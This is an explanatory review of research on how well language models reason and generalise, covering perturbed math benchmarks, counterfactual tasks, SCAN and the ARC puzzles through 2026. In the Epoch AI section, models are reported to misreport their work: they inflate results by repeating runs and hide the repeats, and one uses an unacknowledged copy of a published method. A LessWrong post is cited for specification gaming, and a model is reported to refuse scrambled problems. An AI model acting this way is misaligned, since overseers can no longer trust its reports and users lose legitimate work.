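| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, but neither had much effect on the strongest models. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy for all of them. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt helped some weaker models but not several stronger ones.

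Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not reasoning logically but trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

### Addition in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had reached a similar but milder conclusion by changing the rules of tasks instead of their wording. Their 11 "counterfactual tasks" included programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

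The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base nine, which has only the digits 0 to 8. To add 27 and 15, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. You write 3, carry 1, and get 43. GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base ten but only 38.6% in base nine.

To check that GPT-4 had understood the instructions, the researchers asked it which number follows a given one in base 9. It got 90% of these right, so confusion about the rules can't explain most of its errors on the main task. On that task, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in base 9. After 16 worked examples, its base-9 score rose to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist, since the models usually beat random guessing on the changed tasks but did much better on the familiar ones.

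### Memorized patterns, leaked tests or careless mistakes

At least three explanations could account for these drops, and they make different predictions:

- *Memorized patterns.* A model has learned that problems mentioning a smaller group usually involve subtraction, and it subtracts without regard to the meaning. It should do badly on irrelevant facts and unfamiliar rules.
- *Contamination.* The test questions and their answers were in the training data, so the model remembers some of the answers. Its score should drop as soon as anyone changes the questions, and the lower score is the more accurate measure of its ability.
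- *Carelessness.* The model picks the right method but slips in the calculation. Errors should increase with the size of the numbers and mostly disappear if a computer does the arithmetic.

Contamination can't explain most of the drop in scores caused by the irrelevant clause. GPT-4o scored almost the same on the new versions of the questions as on the originals, but lost over 30 points when the clause was added.

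The smaller drops from new names and numbers may partly be noise. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on 50 sets of 100 questions and found it noteworthy that Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected to how they had interpreted this variation. If a model has an 82% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or about 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 17 points through chance alone.

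Phi-3.5-mini's original score is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 questions. The model answered 88 correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. That range includes its 82.1% score on the new versions.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new questions could involve larger numbers. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in that question right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones and 82.1% with numbers from the template. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was under one point.

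In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but thought that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main argument.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, and for four of those the effect was no longer significant after an adjustment for larger numbers. For phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, as the carelessness explanation predicts. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except memorized patterns.

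A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. But the broad claim that changing a problem's names and numbers exposes a lack of reasoning looks weak, and it was never strong for the best models of 2024. These criticisms don't apply to the test that adds an irrelevant clause, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their study.

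### Irrelevant facts in 2026

Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a reconstruction of them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each was irrelevant and kept only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a reader might reasonably use to correct the score.

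With all the clauses included, the test reproduced the drop that Apple had reported. With only the 117, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between zero and two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o is one of the models that had done badly in 2024, so the improvement came from cleaner questions and not just from better models. On this reading, many of the original errors were reasonable guesses about why someone had mentioned the extra fact. (People make such guesses too.)

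The post probably goes too far in treating the original finding as an artifact. A language model chose which clauses to keep, so the filter may have favored clauses that language models can easily ignore. Some of the original errors are also hard to excuse. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% when a question gave the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that they had been 10% cheaper last year, and asked what a customer should pay now.

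*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 school problems. Irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. The stronger models also mostly handled rewording and new formats. The effect has therefore nearly disappeared for school arithmetic, at least when the extra fact is clearly irrelevant.

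### Altered competition problems

Rewording can lower scores more on harder problems. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, altered all 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for university students, between 1938 and 2024. They made four versions of each problem by renaming its variables. In the most misleading version, a volume might be called "surfacearea". A fifth version changed the setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof.

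Across 18 models, renaming lowered scores slightly, and a new setting lowered them more. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% on the original problems to 38.6% in the new settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 63.5%. The gap persisted in stronger models, and Hao and colleagues concluded that the main remaining weakness is carrying a proof plan over to a changed setting.

The new problems may simply be harder. In one, about the shape of a buoy, the original answer is a neat expression with a square root, while the altered version requires solving a cubic equation. Both versions can be solved with the same plan, but the altered one leaves more room for error. Contamination may also have raised the scores on the originals, although most of the older problems had circulated only in scanned books. Hao and colleagues found that giving a model the start of an expert's solution helped much more after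 a renaming than after a change of setting, so the two kinds of failure seem to have different causes.

Garbling the text without changing the mathematics does less harm to leading models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, an American contest for school students, and transformed the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the models how to undo each change and ran the leading models eight times on each problem.

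Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

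These transformations are much stranger than ordinary rewording, so a small drop is impressive. But they don't rule out contamination, because the problem and its answer stay the same. A model that had memorized an AIME answer could unscramble the text and recall it.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lost accuracy on competition problems when researchers rephrased them, renamed variables or added distracting facts. It presents these drops as examples, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. Irrelevant facts and new settings therefore probably now cause errors on harder problems instead of school problems.

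### Paraphrases, formats and typing errors

The wording of a prompt used to greatly affect a model's performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers gave a model the same task in several wordings. Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored about 55% with the best wording and 9% with the worst. Its scores also varied slightly more between wordings than those of the smallest model in its family, which supports the skeptics' view that scale alone would not help.

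More recent drops are smaller, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on average when researchers paraphrased the questions and 9.3 when they altered individual words. They ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking to save computing power, so it might have done better with more reasoning.

Reasoning step by step doesn't always help. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 school problems from 42% to 90%, but that the score with reasoning fell to 70% when typing errors were added. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and lacked the extensive reasoning training of later models, so this result doesn't show how they would perform.

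A small gap between two wordings is also hard to interpret without repeated runs, since a model may answer the same prompt differently, as agents do on repeated tasks. The gap between the best and worst wording tends to widen as researchers try more wordings, even if the model's sensitivity stays the same. An average drop over many paraphrases, like the one for GPT-5, is a better measure.

### Unfamiliar rules since GPT-4

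There is much less evidence on counterfactual tasks. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) includes a small test with numbers in bases other than ten, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem. This suggests that the base-nine failure had lessened by 2024, when both models came out, but the test did not repeat Wu and colleagues' two-digit sums.

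Smaller models can still rely on what they have memorized, even after reinforcement learning that rewards correct reasoning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two such models did far worse when a problem's rules contradicted familiar facts. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written reasoning, the models recited the familiar fact instead of applying the new rule.

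No one seems to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on all 11 tasks. GPT-4's results from 2023 are a poor guide to how those models would do. Rerunning the tests would take little work, because Wu and colleagues released their code and data.

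## How well do models handle cases unlike their training data?

Models still often fail on cases that differ systematically from their training data. But developers now train them on so much data that fewer everyday cases are new to them. In 2026, AI also solved open mathematical problems, whose answers could not have been in its training data.

In the classical definition, a distribution shift occurs when the data a model is trained on and the data it is later tested or used on come from different probability distributions. Applying this definition requires knowing the training distribution. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, developers often keep their training data secret, and they train in several stages, each with its own data. A programming request in an odd format may be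 ordinary compared with the web pages from the first stage but unusual compared with the example instructions from a later one. If the model fails on it, the cause may be poor instruction-following rather than missing knowledge.

When a model is trained on most of the public web, nobody can be sure that a given input is unlike its training data, so researchers who want a clear case usually have to create one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small language model from scratch on simple stories generated by GPT-4. These stories contain practically no typing errors, so any typing error would be new to the model.

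Three situations are worth separating:

- In a *natural shift*, the task stays the same but the circumstances change, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a biologist moves a camera to another forest.
- In a *new combination*, every part is familiar but the arrangement is not.
- A *new problem* requires a method that the model has not seen.

### Photographs and drawings

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the standard benchmark of natural shifts. One part of it has 323,847 pictures of 182 animal species, taken by automatic cameras in locations that differ in camera angle, lighting and vegetation (*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, 2025). WILDS scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, and they would be hard to interpret because those models may have trained on the benchmark's public images.

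Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, got around this problem by controlling the training data for CLIP, a type of network that learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP had recognized objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier networks, and many researchers took this as a sign that it could generalize beyond its training data. But its training pictures came from the web, which is full of sketches and paintings. Some of the same team had earlier removed close copies of the test pictures and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were still artwork.

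This time they labeled 19,000 pictures by hand, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to select 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on others of the same size. "Drawings" in the table includes paintings, clip art and other artwork.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
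| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million drawings | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The network trained only on photographs learned something that carries over to drawings, since its 17.8% accuracy is much better than guessing. Networks trained on more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy. But on most sets of drawings, the networks trained only on photographs got about 40% as many right as networks trained on a random sample, and this ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

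As the skeptics would have predicted, more data of the same kind therefore did not close the gap. In practice, though, developers scale up by collecting more of the web, which includes drawings. Someone who wants software to recognize sketches has little reason to care whether it generalized or had seen sketches before. The difference matters for pictures that aren't on the web, such as those from a hospital's new scanner, where the limitation may well persist.

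### New combinations of known parts

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether neural networks can do the same. The benchmark, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump thrice" means three jumps. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, then the leading design for machine translation. The table shows the best average result on each test.

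| Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks also trained on every combination of the other verbs. "Turn left" was easier because the left-turn action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts, while they had seen the jump action in only one. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalize, but they needed many examples, whereas a person who knows the rule needs none. Some of their errors would be bizarre in a person. For example, one network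 correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, had similar trouble when they replaced recurrent networks. On COGS, a test of converting English sentences into their logical structure, they scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentences and 16–35% on new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

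Specialized systems have since nearly solved SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a score of 99.6% for a system that was trained on randomly generated grammars and given SCAN's rules during testing. Ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new sentence patterns. Most of the successful methods need either extra training data or a major redesign, and *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) notes that nobody has shown that the redesigns work at scale beyond such tests.

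SCAN cannot test whether leading language models handle unfamiliar combinations of words, because their training data includes "jump twice" and countless similar phrases. The nearest recent equivalent is probably the altered Putnam problems, where a known proof plan has to work in a new setting. OpenAI's o3 scored about 13 points lower on these than on the originals, which is a real weakness but a much smaller drop than the one from 99.8% to 1.2% on SCAN.

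### Step-by-step reasoning in small models

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether writing out intermediate steps helps a model with new combinations. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One, here called *replace*, swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other, *move*, puts the first letter at the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The training examples showed the string after each operation.

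The models got 100% of problems right when the combination of operations had appeared in their training. When they had trained on replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace, they got only 0.01% of move–move problems right. They always got the intermediate step right but almost always got the final answer wrong, because they continued with a combination from their training. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no problems right with strings of three or five letters.

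Models trained only on replace–move problems answered every move–replace problem correctly, but got the intermediate step wrong every time. They had performed the operations in the familiar order, which gives the same final answer for these two operations. In a similar test with a third operation, where order does affect the answer, models scored zero.

Zhao and colleagues also offered a theorem. If the worst possible error on one case is B, then with high probability

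test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small sampling term

where Δ, the distance between the training and test distributions, runs from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit on error, so it helps explain why models do well close to their training data. It cannot show that they must do badly far from it. If the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1, and with right-or-wrong scoring (B = 1) the theorem merely limits the error rate to something above 200%. The case for failure rests on the experiments.

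In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 adjustable connections is too small to represent one with billions. He also argued that these problems require computation rather than reasoning, since the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Finally, he criticized the lack of a comparison with people, who also reason badly outside their fields.

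The current version of the study partly addresses the objection about size by including models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion connections, and two existing language models trained further on the letter problems. On new combinations, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%, so size alone did not help much, at least up to 14 billion connections.

The training was extremely narrow, however. Training on three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn the operations as separate parts, and models quickly learned new combinations when these made up about 0.015% of their further training data. The study is good evidence that models trained on a narrow set of problems learn narrow skills, but it is weaker evidence about leading models, which train on an enormous variety of problems. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on leading models because they don't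 know what the training data left out.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of how models handle new problems. The two leading models tested had finished training too early to have seen SDPO, a recently published method in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI asked both models to invent a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access.

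The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when the two were compared after equal training time. A more generous comparison gives 35%, but it doesn't account for Sol's method making training much slower. Even this gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up omitted them.

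By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by using a partial copy of SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the published result, nor did Fable 5 when it was given the paper. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, so Sol's 15% does not measure inventiveness alone.

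A single method provides limited evidence, but other tests of open-ended research also found weaknesses in AI models' work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project, CRUX, in which researchers graded agents' papers on their own research questions and rejected them. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning projects that required them to design their own experiments and measures of success. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that a study of 900 AI agents found their work rigorous but less novel than that of human scientists.

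### Why open mathematical problems have gone better

In the same year, AI solved many open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it must take to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithm could not have come from the model's training data, because nobody had found one and much of the published research assumed that none existed.

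Comparing the mathematical results with Epoch AI's test is unfair. Laboratories announce the problems they solve but rarely the ones they try and fail to solve, whereas Epoch AI chose its task in advance and reported the failure. The mathematical results also came partly from internal models that may be much stronger than Sol or Fable 5.

Still, the kind of problem probably matters too. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof, and a model can try many approaches with little time or compute. A new training method has to be tested in experiments that are slow, expensive and noisy. If each run took 50 of the 3,000 hours, a model could test only 60 ideas, and a small improvement might be indistinguishable from luck.

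A machine learning task supports this explanation. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, describes a challenge to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on one chip. Each attempt is short and produces a single number. Fable 5 beat the existing record and, as the title suggests, was also good at exploiting loopholes in the task. Machine learning as a subject was therefore not the obstacle. But speeding up a known procedure may take less originality than inventing a new one, so the difficulty of getting feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

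The mathematical results also count against the claim that networks only interpolate between their training examples. If a new proof counts as interpolation because it combines known techniques, then so does much human mathematics, and the claim no longer identifies anything that networks cannot do. SCAN and the letter problems still support Marcus's narrower observation that a network may learn a rule that fits its examples but fails just outside them. In both cases, the training examples were of few kinds and the network had no way to check its answers.

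## What did the ARC puzzles show about the skeptics' claims?

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how well machines handle unfamiliar problems. The results support the skeptics' view that making language models bigger would not be enough, but not the idea that deep learning could never solve such problems. For years, language models solved almost none of the puzzles, even as the models grew. They improved quickly once developers trained them to reason, and by September 2026 the best model scored at least 95% on all three versions of the test.

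### Intelligence as efficiency

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks their developers did not know about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Knowledge and practice have to be equal because developers can use either to make up for a lack of intelligence.

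ARC, short for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, applies this idea to colored grids. Each puzzle has about three pairs of grids that demonstrate a rule, and a new grid to which the solver must apply it. Here is a simple made-up example with two pairs:

- In the first pair, a black grid with five rows and five columns has a red cell at the left end of row 2 and a gray cell at the right end. In the output, the three cells between them are red too.
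- In the second pair, the red cell is at the top of column 4 and the gray cell is at the bottom. Again, the three cells between them turn red.
- The new grid has a blue cell at the right end of row 4, a gray cell in column 2 of the same row, and another gray cell in the top left corner.

Most people would color the two cells between the blue cell and the gray cell in row 4 blue and change nothing else. The rule is that a colored cell extends in a straight line until it reaches a gray one. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. Neither demonstration contained blue or a line running left, so a solver that had learned only to extend red cells right or down would fail.

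Chollet took several precautions against memorization. Each of the 1,000 puzzles was different, and 200 of them were kept secret. People wrote them by hand, because a developer might reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, counting small numbers, and recognizing simple shapes.

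He wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to tackle ARC. He expected a solution to come from software that searches for a short program that reproduces the demonstrations. He thought a system that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a handful of examples, but he called this highly speculative and warned that the puzzles might have unintelligent shortcuts.

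### ARC-AGI-1 and the claim about scale

The 2019 puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, were a good test of the claim that scaling alone would not fix deep learning's weaknesses. If scores had risen steadily as language models grew, that claim would have been in trouble. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that they rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Programs that simply tried out huge numbers of possible rules could reach up to 50%. (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the test. Chollet started it with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop.)

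In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles, at an estimated cost of $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

Chollet, who wrote the report, called this a genuine breakthrough and said that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same result. He argued that an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures and retrieves the one that best fits a prompt, so it fails when a puzzle needs a new one. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, but Chollet speculated that it searched through many possible chains of thought until it found a combination of steps that worked. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

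Even in 2024, an ordinary language model could score much higher than 5% with the right software around it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% in June 2024 by having a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The run cost about $40,000.

Very small networks have also made progress. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 76,000 adjustable connections that solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. For each puzzle, it started from random settings and trained only on that puzzle. Another network, with 7 million connections, reached 45%. Deep learning could therefore make progress on ARC after all, and some of the methods that worked needed very little scale.

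### ARC-AGI-2 and practicing for the test

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format, but their rules involve more steps, and people take about 300 seconds to solve one instead of 30. If o3's success had come from a general ability to work out new rules, reasoning models would probably do fairly well on the new puzzles too.

Models did badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3%, a result relayed in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which gives the average person's score as 60%. The table adds later scores from Chollet and colleagues and from ARC Prize's *Results*.

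| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 at medium effort | 3% |
| November 2025 | Winner of ARC Prize's competition, at $0.20 per puzzle | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81 per puzzle | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness that repeatedly revises its answers, at $31 per puzzle | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
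| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The competition score comes from a different set of secret puzzles, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions with software, and train on the reasoning that worked. After the model has trained on millions of these puzzles, a secret puzzle may closely resemble one it has already seen. In a Fast Company interview quoted by wjfox and funkervogt, in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet said he believed that OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train for ARC-AGI-2 in this way, which he called "preemptive brute forcing".

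*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. That is ARC's color code, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently trained on ARC material, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public. The published evidence doesn't show that Google generated millions more. But Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test should be impossible to practice for, and ARC-AGI-2 probably did not meet that standard, so its scores are weaker evidence of how well models solve new problems than they appear to be.

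### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid, and the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player moves a symbol around a map and has to work out how to change it to match another. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work differently, so practicing on the public games should help less.

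This version could show whether a model can find out what to do when nobody demonstrates it. It also measures something closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it counts how many actions a player needs to learn and complete each level. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. (The rule ignores how much a model learned in training, which his definition would include.)

If the human reference for a level is h actions and an AI completes it in a actions, the AI scores

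(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets 25%. ARC Prize stops an AI when it has used five times the reference number, by which point completing the level would earn only 4%. (The paper's printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.)

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15, so a player who completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%. These rules push weak results close to zero. An AI that completed only the first level of every such game, with twice the reference number of actions, would score 1.7%. When the test came out, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

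ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation changed the human reference from the second-best player on each level to the median player among those who completed it. A single lucky choice could make the second-best player's count almost impossible to match. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, and the foundation made them when leading models still scored close to zero.

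Because of the higher maximum, a perfect score no longer requires matching the reference on every level. Suppose the reference is 20 actions on each of five levels, and an AI takes 16 on each of the first four and 22 on the last. It earns the maximum of 115% on each of the first four levels and 83% on the fifth. The weighted average is 104%, which is capped at 100%.

The reference is also harder to match than the term "median human" suggests, since it leaves out everyone who got stuck. People completed 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two people completed each one.

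### From below 1% to 99.9%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record 1.5% for Opus 4.8. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then gave two scores for the model that OpenAI released in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the model was tested with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down whatever it needs to remember. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table shows Astra's score at each level of reasoning effort and the average cost per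 game across the set's 55 games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

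About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the Standard harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

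TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. It argued that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is right, but the improvement is also large when both models' reasoning is preserved. Under that condition, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on harder ones.

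Both harnesses are useful. The Standard harness tests whether a model can decide what to write down, and its conditions are the same for every company. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use these models and to how the human testers played, since the testers could remember what they had been thinking.

ARC Prize originally excluded harnesses from its official results, because a person who knows the games can build solutions into a harness. In early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter uses general features that OpenAI offers to any developer, so this objection applies much less to it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

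With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more exploration than people do. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) described action efficiency as revealing "a clear divide" between people and AI. The best entry at the preview stage had used about 256,000 actions to complete 18 levels. ARC Prize now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

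Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, far more than the roughly $13 per attempted game that ARC Prize paid its human testers before bonuses.

### Scale or new methods

Chollet attributes the progress on ARC to new methods. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that training on more data could not solve ARC-AGI-1, and that the breakthrough came from letting models reason before answering. It reports that in March 2026, language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles, though they were far larger and better trained than GPT-3. This is probably the best evidence from ARC for the claim that scaling alone would not be enough.

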